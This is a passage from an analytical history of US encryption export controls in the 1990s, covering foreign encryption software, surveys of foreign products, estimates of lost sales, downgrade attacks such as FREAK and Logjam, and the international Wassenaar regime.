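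Most cases were less purely foreign than this, because foreign programmers often wrote their own code for American ideas. SSLeay is the best example. Netscape, an American company, had designed SSL, a protocol that protects connections between a web browser and a website. It could sell Americans a browser with 128-bit keys, but the version it could readily export had 40-bit keys. The export rules did not prevent Eric Young, an Australian, from reading how SSL worked and writing a full-strength version, which he and a colleague, Tim Hudson, posted on the internet in 1995.

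SSLeay was a library of code that other programmers could build into their own products. *RSA Down Under* (McLellan 1999) says that Young wrote all the ciphers for SSL by himself. In December 1995, *SSLeay 0.5.1* (Young 1995) described the library as reasonably stable and gave Young's street address in Annerley, Australia. Full-strength SSL was therefore available abroad while the protocol was still new. Anyone could use the code for free if they credited its source. The RSA patent did not apply in Australia, so Young could distribute the code without the license an American would have needed from the patent holders.

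Programmers soon combined SSLeay with Apache, a free web server, to run secure websites. When Young and Hudson left for commercial jobs in 1998, other developers continued their work under the name OpenSSL. According to OpenSSL (2018), the project began with a conversation between two Apache developers, Mark Cox and Ralf Engelschall, on October 14, 1998. They published the first version on December 23, using two public releases of SSLeay and a third, unreleased one. Foreign developers could now maintain a widely used encryption library without Young and Hudson.

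SSH, which lets people log in to a distant computer over a strongly encrypted connection, came from Finland. Its users didn't have to learn anything about ciphers. James Donald, in a comment on a Financial Cryptography post, called it the best example of a tool that is secure without making the user think about security. At least for people who administered computers, programs like this weakened the officials' argument that encryption outside the standard American products would remain inconvenient.

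The knowledge behind these programs was easy to find. *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* (Denning, 1997) mentions a website with links to software for every cipher in Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, and notes that anyone could download such software from countries that did not control its export. Programmers outside the United States therefore often did not have to turn the published mathematics into code themselves.

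### Moving the programming abroad

American companies could also own foreign subsidiaries that made strong encryption, but from the end of 1996 Americans needed a license to help foreigners develop it. C2Net, a small company that sold a web server called Stronghold, built up a development team overseas, so it could sell Stronghold worldwide with strong encryption. Most of its American competitors offered foreign customers a weakened product. Young and Hudson worked for C2Net in 1998.

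In the most elaborate case, RSA Data Security announced a Brisbane subsidiary in January 1999, with Eric Young and Tim Hudson on its staff, and a commercial library based on SSLeay. John Young's *RSA Gets SSLeay, Eric, Tim* (1999) reproduces part of the announcement. The Commerce Department told the Wall Street Journal that the product was legal only if it had been made without American technology or personnel.

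It apparently took months to prove this. McLellan, who consulted for RSA's parent company but heard the story secondhand, says that Young had to document a non-American source for every part of the library, and that he threw out and rewrote any part for which he could not. The hardest case was RC4, a cipher owned by RSA. Someone had worked out how it operated and published the result anonymously, so nobody could show that the source was foreign. Young wrote a new version from conference proceedings available in technical libraries around the world. RSA's engineers then produced the company's original code to show how different the two were.

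Australian and American officials eventually certified the library as entirely Australian, and Australia licensed its sale to all but a few "pariah" nations. Years earlier, RSA had bought a DES program from Young for use in its American products. That purchase required no such investigation because the code was being imported into the United States.

RSA's announcement said that American companies could now offer strong encryption worldwide by using the Australian library. But by Hecker's account, a program that contained no encryption still counted as encryption software if it was specially designed to call an encryption library. An American company therefore could not simply export a product designed to call the Australian library, or import the library and re-export it as part of the product. The safest solution was to have foreigners write the code connecting the product to the library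 outside the United States.

Volunteer projects faced similar limits. OpenBSD, a free operating system, was based in Canada, where Americans could send encryption without a license. But the American rules also covered foreign products that contained controlled American components, so American encryption code in OpenBSD could have restricted where the Canadians sent the whole system. FreeS/WAN, which encrypted internet traffic for Linux computers, let only non-Americans write its code as a precaution. Who had written each piece of encryption, and where, mattered to both projects.

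### Repairing American browsers

Many people abroad already had an American browser with 40-bit keys and did not want a new program. Foreign programmers found several ways to strengthen the browser's encryption. Their methods required a copy of the American browser, but Netscape could lawfully export the weak version, so nobody had to smuggle it.

One such add-on, SafePassage, was available by May 1997. Denning explains that it sat between the user's browser and a website. The browser used its 40-bit encryption to communicate with SafePassage, which used 128-bit encryption to communicate with the site. Since SafePassage ran on the user's own computer, data sent over the internet did not depend on the weak encryption.

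Fortify for Netscape, a program by the Australian Farrell McKay, modified the browser. According to McLellan, McKay exploited a design weakness in the encryption module, which NSA had approved for export, to raise the module to full strength. Neither the export license nor NSA's technical review could stop a user in Australia from modifying the browser afterwards. In Germany, the company Brokat entered internet banking by selling banks stronger encryption than the exported American browsers contained.

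In 1998 Netscape published the source code of its browser under the name Mozilla. Anyone could then modify the program without looking for weaknesses in the finished version. But the export rules still applied to published encryption software, so Netscape removed the encryption before publishing the code. The rules also covered programs designed to call encryption, so Netscape had to remove the connections to the ciphers as well. Otherwise, people abroad could have added SSLeay and had a strong browser almost at once.

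McLellan reports that a team led by Young and Hudson restored full-strength SSL to Netscape's browser overnight. Anyone could download their version, Cryptozilla, without restriction. They could work this fast because they already had a complete encryption library and Netscape had given them the rest of the browser.

However, users had to know that the exported browser's encryption was weak, then find and install the fix, so the agencies' argument about convenience still applied, though less strongly.

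### Duplicate code and excluded programmers

All this separate development took a lot of programmers' time. RSA ended up with two encryption libraries, partly because Young had to rewrite code whose foreign origin he could not prove. The people who scanned PGP 5.0 from printed books spent over 1,000 hours recovering a text that PGP Inc. already had on its computers. They also had to persuade users to trust their copy. Ingmar Camphausen, who had proofread the first set of books, became curious when version 5.5 appeared so quickly, and asked whether its makers had received any special support. He thought the credibility of the international website and the new version depended on a satisfactory answer.

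PGP also split into competing versions, though the main cause was again the patent. In 1994 MIT announced version 2.6, made in cooperation with RSA Data Security. MIT designed it so that earlier versions that infringed RSA's patents could not read messages it created after September 1 of that year. The patent did not apply abroad, but users there still wanted to write to Americans, so programmers outside the United States released their own editions, which could handle the new messages and still write ones that older programs could read. The American and international editions then used different code for the same RSA calculations. Even if the export controls had been abolished, the patent would have remained a reason to keep the editions separate.

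The people who wrote the software also took legal risks. Young and Hudson lived outside the reach of most American export rules. But after they restored Mozilla's encryption, a defense official suggested prosecuting them under Australia's Weapons of Mass Destruction Act. Other members of the government did not support him, and the communications minister described Australian cryptography policy as a business opportunity.

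The most lasting harm to the free software projects was probably the loss of American contributors. Cox and Engelschall had planned OpenSSL in San Francisco, but McLellan noted a few months later that the law prevented Americans from joining its international development work. Hecker explained that all the license exceptions for encryption required programs in finished form. Sending encryption source code electronically to any country except Canada therefore required an individual license, which the government would grant only under very special circumstances. If a programmer in Boston found a mistake in OpenSSL's encryption, she could not email the corrected code to a developer in London without such a license, and explaining how to fix it could also count as technical assistance.

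Under the export rules, Americans could use foreign encryption libraries but for the most part could not help improve them until the Commerce Department made an exception for published source code in January 2000.

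## How many foreign products there were and how good they were

Foreign encryption products included free programs such as SSLeay and hundreds of commercial products, but in early 1993 nobody had a full list of the commercial ones. The Software Publishers Association commissioned one that May. Walker presented the results to Congress in October, and his company, Trusted Information Systems (TIS), continued the survey until the end of 1997. Both organizations had a stake in the results, since the association was lobbying against the controls and TIS could not export its own email program.

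The researchers looked for products that encrypted text, files or data communications, and left out voice and fax encryption. They gathered names from trade journals, reference guides, members of the association and requests posted on the internet. Where they could, they obtained the product literature, had at least two people read it and telephoned the maker about anything unclear. Officials from the Commerce Department and NSA reviewed the method with them in July 1993 and, by Walker's account, seemed satisfied that it was sound.

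By October 1993 the list had 264 foreign products from 21 countries. Britain made 86 of them and Germany 33, while seven countries had one each. *Encryption Policy for the Global Information Infrastructure* (Hoffman 1995) gives a foreign total of 394 a year later. In 1999 Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University and the former research division of TIS updated the foreign half of the list. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied for looser controls, paid part of the cost.

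| Date of count | Foreign products | Foreign countries | American products | Foreign share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1993 | 264 | 21 | 288 | 48% |
| October 1994 | 394 | not given separately | 476 | 45% |
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 | 963 | 41% |
| May 1999 | 805 | 35 | not updated | unknown |

The survey counted two and a half times as many foreign products in 1997 as in 1993, but more than three times as many American ones, so the foreign share fell while the controls were in force. This is awkward for the survey's sponsors. American researchers may have found American products more easily, and American firms had a large home market in which the controls did not apply. Still, the growth in foreign products alone does not prove that the industry was moving abroad.

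### How the list grew

Some of the increase came from searching longer. In three weeks, Hoffman and colleagues posted a call for information on newsgroups and mailing lists and searched the web, where they found most of their new products. They expected that a longer search would have found many more, and they are probably right.

The survey that counted 805 foreign cryptography products in May 1999 seems to have removed nothing from its December 1997 list of 656. It reports 149 products new to the market since then, and the total rose by exactly 149. Software companies often fail or drop products, so some of the 656 had probably been discontinued in those seventeen months. The team rechecked only some of the old entries and did not guarantee the list's accuracy. The 805 is therefore better read as the number of foreign products recorded since 1993 than as the number on sale in May 1999.

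The survey listed each named product separately, whether it was a chip, a finished program or a kit for programmers. Mexico's count rose from one product to six because the researchers found one company, Seguridata, that sold five. The survey's scope may also have widened. The 1993 team left out voice and fax products, but the 1999 form had questions about both, and the database had a category for each.

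### Ciphers and key lengths

Many of the foreign products counted were irrelevant to the dispute over American software. Of the 264 foreign products in 1993, 123 used DES, the 56-bit cipher that American firms could seldom export, and the researchers had confirmed 58 of these as software programs or programming kits. Most of the foreign market was still in hardware. For an American company with a DES program it could not export, the relevant count of foreign competitors was 58, about a fifth of the total. That was easily enough to refute the claim that no such programs existed.

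A product without DES was not necessarily weak. The Russian program that Walker's team bought used GOST, which he described as the Russian equivalent of DES, and other products used the Swiss cipher IDEA. But many makers used their own unpublished ciphers, whose strength outsiders could not easily judge.

By 1999 DES no longer counted as strong, so Hoffman and colleagues counted the products with ciphers that allowed longer keys. They found at least 167 among the 805, or about 21 percent. At least 123 offered Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three different keys. IDEA appeared in 54, Blowfish in at least 36, CAST-128 in 12 and RC5 in two. These counts add up to more than 167 because many products offered a choice of ciphers.

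The count of 167 is not exact, because the researchers sorted products by the name of the cipher. Blowfish accepts keys from 32 to 448 bits, and the researchers could say only that many of the products using it appeared to use the longest. Check Point, an Israeli firm, offered CAST with both 40-bit and 128-bit keys. The count also left out private ciphers of any key length, including one with 64-bit keys from the British firm Sophos. The true number was probably higher than 167, but most of the 805 products may still have offered nothing stronger than DES.

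### How good the products were

Walker called the DES programs his team had bought first rate, but he gave no test results. The TIS researchers were more cautious in 1999. They had bought a number of foreign products over the years and downloaded many more. They had seen good and bad work both in the United States and abroad, and they thought the quality was comparable on average. They did not say how many products they had examined or how they had examined them, and in their call for information they promised only to examine product specifications.

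Specifications are a poor guide to security. A brochure would not have revealed a flaw like the one Goldberg's group found in Netscape's browser. Yet the 1999 survey depended heavily on product descriptions, as a harmless error in its report shows. The report lists one Finnish program as using "168-bit DES", which does not exist and must be Triple DES.

There was better evidence that foreigners could design ciphers. When the US government invited candidates for a successor to DES, ten of the fifteen came from outside the United States. If foreign products were worse, it was probably not because foreigners lacked the mathematics. But the number of foreign candidates is little evidence of whether a particular foreign company had written its program carefully.

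### What NSA found in 28 products

The government had people who could test the programs properly. In late 1994 the White House ordered a study of the international market for encryption software, and the Commerce Department and NSA finished it in July 1995. In December the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued for its release and reported that, according to the commerce secretary, NSA and the White House science office were delaying it (EPIC 1995). A declassified version came out on January 11, 1996.

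Reinsch (1996), in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*, explained the method to a Senate committee. NSA's cryptanalysts studied 28 foreign software products that the government had managed to buy. Staff at 31 American embassies reported on local demand and estimated the American share of the market. The Commerce Department also sent a questionnaire to about 200 companies, asking what the controls had cost them, but only 36 replied. Reinsch called this disappointing and concluded that many firms could not or would not estimate the damage.

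*PRD/NSC 48*, a page kept by the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces a press release stating that some of the 28 products were less secure than their makers advertised. Neither the press release nor Reinsch said how many, which ones or how bad they were, so "some" could mean three products or twenty. NSA had a reason to withhold the details, since a company that learned of a flaw would fix it, and NSA also wanted the controls to stay. The finding is still believable, because weak security software was common everywhere and these were the only examiners in the debate who broke ciphers for a living.

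The finding also slightly supports the critics' case. If NSA had found all 28 programs inadequate, the government would presumably have said so. Most likely, some of them worked as advertised. A foreign buyer who wanted to keep secrets from the United States needed only one of those, but would have had difficulty telling which programs they were.

Reinsch's main finding was that American firms still dominated. They made the overwhelming majority of general-purpose programs with encryption, such as word processors and databases, in both domestic and foreign markets, and had few viable foreign competitors. Most used keys of 40 bits or less so that their makers could export them freely. In software made specifically for security, American firms faced competition abroad from Britain, Germany and Israel, among others.

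This largely explains how both sides could cite facts. The foreign programs that Walker's team had bought were all utilities for encrypting files or disks on a personal computer, which belong to the specialized market. The government could acknowledge that all of them existed and still say, correctly, that the world's word processors came from America with weak encryption or none.

### Buyers who went by the label

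Customers could not measure the strength of encryption, and the study found that they sometimes chose a foreign product because it was labeled as using DES and the American one seemed weaker. Reinsch told the Senate that foreign products advertised as using DES had damaged American competitiveness "regardless of the accuracy of those claims".

The quality of foreign products mattered much more to the argument about intelligence than to the argument about lost business. A badly written German program advertised as using DES hurt an American company as much as a good one, because it took the same customer. But NSA might be able to read messages encrypted with the bad program as easily as those encrypted with the 40-bit American program it replaced. Officials could therefore fairly cite the study's doubts about foreign quality to argue that the controls still protected intelligence. Those doubts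 did not answer the complaint about lost business, and if anything strengthened it, since they suggested that American firms were losing customers to inferior products.

Critics also charged, according to Altman and McGlone, that the study underestimated the harm by neglecting the advantage of being first. Foreign firms find it hard to sell encryption while customers regard American companies as reliable suppliers, and harder still once an American product has become the standard. But if the controls let a foreign company set the standard, American companies may be unable to win the market back. A study of 1995 sales could have found American companies dominant even if they were about to lose the market. This is a fair objection to a study of a single year's sales, but it is also a prediction that the study could not have tested in 1995.

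### Why a count of products proved so little

An advisory panel on encryption, with members from industry, universities, nonprofit groups and the police, shared officials' doubts about the counts. In September 1998 it wrote that counting foreign programs was not an accurate way to measure the effect of the controls. The panel still thought the harm to American industry was "palpable", but it looked for that harm in particular markets where a foreign firm could use strong encryption to sell other software.

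Anyone who knew of a foreign product could fill in the 1999 form, which included an optional question about the approximate number of units sold or distributed. The list of what the database recorded does not include this number, so each product counted equally, regardless of how many customers it had.

Industry funding is less of a problem for the totals than it first appears. A lobby had reason to keep searching and to include products generously, and the failure to remove old entries fits that. But it would have had trouble inventing products, because Walker attached the names of products and companies to his testimony, and anyone could order the products. The government bought 28 itself. I would trust the industry's researchers on whether a product existed, but give less weight to their opinion that its quality was comparable, which nobody outside could check.

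The counts could also understate supply. A foreign company's encrypting telephone counted as one product and could equip only as many people as the company had telephones. A free program on a foreign server also counted as one, but anyone with a computer and an internet connection could use it. If programmers then built that program into their own products, the list gained several entries that all depended on the same code. Because the entries differed this much, their total has no clear meaning.

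The number of foreign products indicates how difficult it would have been to shut off the supply. If there had been only one good program, from one country, the United States could have put pressure on that country's government. By 1999, 35 countries made these products, though nearly three quarters came from eight countries friendly to the United States (Britain, Germany, Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Israel).

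### The count repeated in 2016

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) tried to repeat the 1999 survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. Schneier asked readers of his blog and newsletter to name products, and the team searched app stores, software repositories and published lists. They found 865 products, of which 546 came from 54 foreign countries, 304 were American and the rest had no identifiable country of origin. Germany had 112, the most of any foreign country. About 44 percent of the foreign products were free, and 34 percent were open source, meaning that anyone could read and reuse the code.

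Like the earlier counts, this one was rough and came from people with a position on the policy. The team opposed laws requiring government access to encrypted data and used the survey to argue that criminals would switch to foreign products. Schneier (2016), in *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey*, admitted that the database was incomplete and contained errors. His announcement gave two different totals for foreign products, 546 and 567, and two for foreign suppliers. The team judged quality from marketing material, as its predecessors largely had, and found no reason to think foreign products were better or worse than American ones.

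The foreign total was a third lower than in 1999, although encryption had become far more common. The later survey attributes the drop to the internet, which let customers anywhere get the same product. Differences in how the two surveys searched for products could also explain it. Either way, the count fell while access became easier, which is a good reason not to treat the earlier rise from 264 to 805 as a measure of access.

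Free software is hard to count by product or country, as the example of TrueCrypt in the 2016 survey shows. The anonymous developers of this disk encryption program abandoned it in 2014, and others continued it under new names in at least three countries: France, Germany and Tanzania. The survey team also found 182 projects containing copies of TrueCrypt on the code-sharing site GitHub, but could not say how many were finished products or where most of their developers lived.

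The 1999 survey could not show that export restrictions did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world, although Schneier and colleagues wrote that it had. Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing what people abroad could have obtained without them, including the strong versions of ordinary American programs that companies never shipped. The controls may even have increased the number of foreign products, since Hoffman and colleagues noted that some American firms had paid to start or expand encryption companies overseas.

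## Whether foreign supply led to foreign use

Officials claimed that the availability of foreign encryption products did not mean people used them. The surveys of these products did not count users, so the claim can only be tested indirectly. The best evidence is the software people abroad already had and what happened to encryption after the controls were relaxed.

### Weak encryption by default

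In 1997 Denning estimated that American products made up about 75 percent of general-purpose software on foreign markets, so the encryption that came with a foreign office's ordinary programs was usually the export version. Encryption software itself made up only 1 to 3 percent of the software market.

When a browser connected to a website's server, the connection used the strongest cipher both supported, so the weaker side limited its strength. A user in Frankfurt with a 40-bit export browser from Netscape or Microsoft got a 40-bit connection even to an American bank whose server could handle 128 bits. American web servers also had export editions with the same limit, so a user in Chicago with a full-strength browser got a 40-bit connection to a foreign shop that used one.

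Add-ons like SafePassage could fix this, but there is no good count of how many people installed them. Most websites had no encryption to strengthen anyway. Denning cites a December 1996 report that found 648,613 public websites, of which 10 percent offered SSL. Only 5 percent of those, or about 3,200 sites, had a third-party certificate proving whose site it was.

Americans could buy strong encryption freely, so their behavior gives a rough idea of what foreigners would have done without the controls. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated from a survey of 1,600 business users that 17 percent of American companies used encryption for confidentiality in 1995. In a 1996 survey of 1,300 information security managers, 26 percent used file encryption and 17 percent encrypted telecommunications. These figures are low, especially since security managers presumably used more encryption than most people.

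The comparison is imperfect because the controls may also have discouraged American firms from improving the security of general-purpose software, as the Commerce Department and NSA acknowledged in their market study. But that seems unlikely to explain why nine in ten websites offered no encryption at all, since 40-bit encryption was easy to export and Americans could use 128-bit encryption at home.

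Some demand for encryption was growing quickly. The FBI's computer forensics team encountered encryption in about seven of its 350 cases in 1994 (2 percent) and in 25 to 30 of its 500 cases in 1996 (5 to 6 percent). Officials could cite these figures as a warning, and also as evidence that most suspects still did not encrypt anything.

Even critics of the policy expected slow adoption. In September 1998 the Commerce Department's advisory committee on encryption, whose findings Hoffman and colleagues reprint, predicted that with or without controls, many computer users would not adopt serious security until a lack of encryption had caused major losses.

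### Web traffic after the controls

The January 2000 rules removed most obstacles to exporting strong encryption. If the controls had been the main reason web traffic was unencrypted, the encrypted share should have risen sharply within a few years, as people replaced their browsers, but the rise took far longer. The best long series is Firefox's measure of how many page loads use HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. The figures below are from Willison (2025), who cites statistics from the certificate provider Let's Encrypt, from Threatpost, and from Slashdot's *EFF Applauds 'Massive Change' to HTTPS* (2017).

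| Date | Share of Firefox page loads using HTTPS |
|---|---|
| Start of 2016 | 39% |
| Early 2017 | 50% (two-week average) |
| End of 2017 | 66% |
| December 2025 | about 80% |

Sixteen years after the liberalization, most page loads in Firefox were still unencrypted. Google's figures for its own browser, Chrome, show more encryption. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2014) reports that the encrypted share of Chrome navigations rose from about 27 to 58 percent in the two years to November 2014. This seems to conflict with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's statement, quoted by Price (2016) in *EFF*, that by some measures more than half of page loads in Firefox and Chrome were encrypted for the first time in 2016, but the two figures probably measure different things. Even on Google's figures, nearly three quarters of navigations were unencrypted in late 2012, almost thirteen years after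 the rules changed.

These percentages also overstate HTTPS adoption across the web as a whole. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) point out that most page visits were encrypted because a minority of popular sites supported HTTPS. According to Google's figures, only 13 percent of the top 300,000 sites had adopted HTTPS by November 2014.

Cost and inconvenience explain much of the delay. A site needed a certificate, which could cost hundreds of dollars a year, and the Internet Health Report adds that HTTPS was difficult to set up. Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically in December 2015. Helme reports in *The encrypted web is coming* that the encrypted share in Firefox grew by about one percentage point every four months before then, and by about one a month afterwards. At the earlier pace, going from 39 to 66 percent would have taken nine years instead of two.

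Let's Encrypt was only partly responsible for the spread of HTTPS. At the same time, browser makers were pressing sites to encrypt, and hosting companies such as WordPress.com, Shopify and Squarespace turned HTTPS on by default, which protected the sites they hosted without any effort by the owners.

Officials in the 1990s were right that people mostly used whatever encryption came with the products they already had. Certificates, which NSA's William Crowell had called essential, also turned out to be a serious bottleneck. But the same inertia kept most web traffic readable for more than a decade after the government stopped enforcing weak defaults, which makes the export controls look less important.

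Page-load counts may greatly understate how much the end of the controls helped sites that handled money, because these counts give a news article the same weight as a bank payment. Those sites had good reason to encrypt early, and the difference between 40-bit and 128-bit keys mattered a great deal to them.

The controls may also have had effects that outlasted them. Engineers designed much of the internet when strong encryption was awkward to ship, and might have made it the default if the law had been different. IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet traffic at a lower level than the web, was still optional in 1999. However, encryption also required money and effort for reasons unrelated to export law, so it is hard to say how much of this the controls caused.

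### Brokat and the banks

The best counterexample to the officials' claim is Brokat, a company founded in Stuttgart in 1994 that sold software for internet banking. By September 1998, according to the advisory committee, it had 250 employees, 50 percent of the European internet banking market, and enough American customers to justify a 20-person office in the United States. The committee attributed Brokat's entry into the business to encryption stronger than that of the export browsers.

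Brokat reached ordinary users by selling to banks. It advertised that its 128-bit component could "top up" a 40-bit browser for the duration of a session. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, sold a similar product that diverted web traffic through Java programs with 128-bit encryption. Officials were right that most people would not seek out strong encryption, but an institution with money at stake, such as a bank, could choose it on behalf of thousands of people.

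The case also supports the industry's complaint that weak encryption could cost it sales of other products. Encryption brought in 10 percent or less of Brokat's revenue, and the company had expanded into other software for electronic commerce. Brokat apparently kept its lead even after the home-banking exemption of May 1997, which fits the critics' argument that a lost market is hard to win back.

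Still, Brokat is only one company in one market. The committee did not say whether its 50 percent figure referred to banks, account holders or revenue, and it named internet banking as the only application that a foreign firm had clearly used strong encryption to dominate. Banks are unusual customers because they lose money directly if someone breaks their encryption, and they keep records that the police can request. The administration had exempted banking for much the same reasons, so Brokat's success is better evidence that American firms lost sales than that the government lost access to intelligence.

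Other foreign firms also had many customers. In April 1999, Check Point claimed more than 77,000 installations worldwide and more than 17,000 networks that used its products to encrypt traffic between sites. But its products offered keys as short as 40 bits, so an installation did not necessarily use strong encryption. The United States accounted for 45 percent of its revenue, and customers there could choose other strong products.

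### Estimates of lost American sales

If foreign customers were buying strong encryption elsewhere, American firms should have been losing sales. *Market Analysis*, a student web page from the University of Texas, summarizes two estimates of the losses made by the late 1990s. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, put the cost to the American economy at $37 billion to $96 billion over five years. The Computer Systems Policy Project, an industry group, said American information companies could lose $30 billion to $60 billion in revenue a year by 2000.

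The institute counted both lost sales and indirect effects, and assumed that the controls would not change. It estimated the loss at $1.4 billion to $6.8 billion in 1998 and $17.7 billion to $39 billion in 2002. More than 40 percent of the five-year total fell in 2002, by which time the government had abandoned most of the policy, so nobody could check the largest part of the estimate.

The industry group's figure is even harder to believe as a loss of encryption sales. *Market Analysis* puts the world encryption market at $695 million in 1991. The market grew a lot after that, but an annual loss of $30 billion would be 43 times its 1991 size. The figure only makes sense if it includes computers and other software that customers refused to buy because the encryption was weak. Brokat shows that this happened, but an estimate then depends almost entirely on how often one assumes it did.

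The sales of known foreign suppliers provide another check on the estimates. Data Fellows, a Finnish firm that sold encryption and anti-virus software to customers in more than 100 countries, had sales of $14.1 million in fiscal 1997. About a hundred companies of that size would have been needed to account for even the institute's low estimate for 1998. Check Point was much larger, with $43.8 million in revenue in the first quarter of 1999, but it was among the most successful foreign suppliers and sold nearly half its products to Americans. The comparison is crude, because some customers may have bought nothing and large foreign computer companies could have won some of the sales. It does suggest that most of the sales counted in the large estimates did not go to known encryption suppliers.

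American firms also lost sales for reasons other than short keys. The advisory committee said foreign governments and competitors often told customers that every American product had a back door for the US government. It blamed this partly on the administration's campaign for key recovery. Some countries would not have trusted foreign security products under any policy. Licensing was also a problem, because a customer might give bidders 30 days and ask for assurance of an export license, while American agencies took 30 to 90 days to review an application. German licenses could take as long, but German firms knew they would get them.

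So some American firms lost sales, and in internet banking the losses were probably serious. The estimates of losses in the tens of billions add little to this, and they are hard to reconcile with low foreign use, since customers who did not want encryption would not have turned to foreign suppliers for it.

### Export ciphers in 2015

The controls did harm that neither side in the 1990s seems to have considered. SSL's designers included deliberately weak ciphers in the protocol so that export browsers could connect to full-strength servers. These ciphers used 40-bit secret keys, or public keys of no more than 512 bits. Hardly anyone needed them after 2000, but many server operators left them enabled so that old software would still work.

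In March 2015 researchers led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan at INRIA, a French research institute, showed how to turn these leftovers against modern browsers. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, describes the attack, called FREAK. The attacker has to control some point between the browser and the website, such as a wireless network:

1. The browser asks the server for normal, strong encryption. The attacker changes the request so that it asks for an export cipher.
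2. The server still supports export ciphers, so it replies with a 512-bit public key. The attacker changes the reply to make it look like an answer to the original request.
3. The browser should reject the short key, but because of a bug it accepts it and uses it to encrypt the secret from which both sides will calculate their session keys.
4. The attacker has already broken the 512-bit key, at a cost of about $100, and can read the secret. He can then forge the messages in which browser and server check that nobody has interfered.

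The affected browsers included Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7 percent of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted the export cipher. The share was 26.3 percent for all HTTPS servers and 9.6 percent for those at the million most popular domains. Most of the vulnerable sites with trusted certificates seem to have belonged to content distribution networks, which deliver pages for many other companies. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015), the vulnerable sites also included those of the NSA and the White House, and the FBI's site for reporting tips.

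Operators could fix the problem by turning off the old ciphers. The affected share of servers with trusted certificates fell to 6.5 percent within a week and was 1.8 percent a year later.

Logjam, published later in 2015, used the same trick against Diffie-Hellman, another method for two computers to agree on a key. This time the flaw was in the protocol. The server signed the numbers it sent but not the name of the cipher it had chosen, so a browser could not tell that an export-grade reply was meant for a different request. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that 8.4 percent of HTTPS sites among the top million domains were vulnerable, as were 3.4 percent of all servers with trusted certificates.

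Diffie-Hellman calculations use a large prime number, and 92 percent of the vulnerable popular sites used one of two 512-bit primes. After a week of preparatory calculations for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds.

In 2016 a third attack, DROWN, exploited SSL's oldest version, whose export ciphers sent all but 40 bits of the key unencrypted. When researchers announced the attack, 22 percent of HTTPS servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable, including many that shared keys with other services that supported the old version.

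These percentages measure how many servers an attacker could have exploited, not how many people lost data. The export controls were only part of the cause. FREAK also required a browser bug, and all three attacks worked only where operators had left obsolete features running. But without the controls, the protocol's designers would have had no reason to include the weak ciphers. Adrian and colleagues write that the short Diffie-Hellman keys were originally meant to be breakable only by NSA. By 2015 a team of academics could break them, and Americans were as exposed as anyone else.

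### How much delay the controls bought

People who wanted strong web encryption badly enough could get it abroad by the end of 1995, when SSLeay was available from Australia. The controls delayed them by a few months at most after SSL came into use. Some still had to install an unfamiliar program or trust a foreign supplier, but terrorists and foreign governments had good reasons to do so.

The controls had more effect on ordinary users of American browsers than on people determined to encrypt. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a survey by the Global Internet Liberty Campaign, which opposed the controls, called them "the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption." This is difficult to reconcile with the claim that foreign supply had made the controls pointless, unless one separates the two groups. The controls could fail to stop people determined to encrypt and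 still leave millions of others with 40-bit keys.

SSL came into use in 1995 and the rules changed in January 2000, so the controls could have kept strong encryption out of ordinary exported browsers for about five years, plus however long people kept their old copies. That is an upper limit, because it ignores the banks and other customers who got exceptions and the users who bought foreign products or installed add-ons. The controls also made a difference only for connections that would otherwise have been strongly encrypted. Nine in ten websites did not offer encryption in December 1996, so the agencies could have read most web traffic in those years without export controls.

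## Whether other governments would match American controls

The controls could hold back strong encryption only while foreign companies didn't offer it in the kinds of products that Americans sold with weak ciphers, and whether those companies offered it depended partly on their governments. If Germany had licensed encryption as strictly as the United States did, Brokat could not easily have sold 128-bit software to banks in other countries. An agreement with the eight friendly countries that dominated the industry's list would have covered most of the known foreign supply, but not the free programs people had already downloaded.

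In November 1996 President Clinton appointed David Aaron as special envoy for cryptography to seek such cooperation. Aaron was the American ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 29 mostly rich countries. In a speech to an industry conference in January 1997, published as *Comments by Ambassador David Aaron*, he said that people on every side of the issue agreed that the international reaction would decide whether their approach worked.

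### The exemption inherited from the Cold War

Aaron started from a weak position because most allies had already agreed to allow exports of ordinary encryption software. During the Cold War, Western governments used a committee called COCOM to coordinate restrictions on selling strategic goods, including encryption, to the Soviet bloc. According to the OECD's *Inventory of Controls on Cryptography Technologies* (1998), COCOM decided in 1991 to allow exports of all mass-market software, including software in the public domain, and most members changed their national rules to match. The United States, however, kept most encryption on its Munitions List.

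COCOM dissolved in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with 33 participating states and kept the exemption as its General Software Note. The note exempted software in the public domain and any program that shops sold from stock to anyone and that buyers could install without much help. It set no limit on key length. Austria, for example, wrote the note into its law, so an Austrian company needed no license to export a 128-bit program sold in ordinary shops, while an American company had to apply for one to export the same program.

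Wassenaar was also a loose arrangement, not a treaty. Members changed its lists only by unanimous agreement, and each government decided for itself how to license the listed goods. If one member refused a sale, another could still license an essentially equivalent product to the same buyer, but it had to inform the other members if it did so within three years of the refusal.

According to the OECD, some countries ignored the exemption in the General Software Note and others applied only part of it. Australia required exporters of encryption software to get permission from its Department of Defence, even if the software was in the public domain, and its signals intelligence agency reviewed the applications. Yet SSLeay, the free library behind many secure websites, came from Australia. Australian law did not make clear how the controls applied to programs sent over the internet, so SSLeay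 may have spread worldwide without the government ever deciding to allow it.

### Aaron's mission

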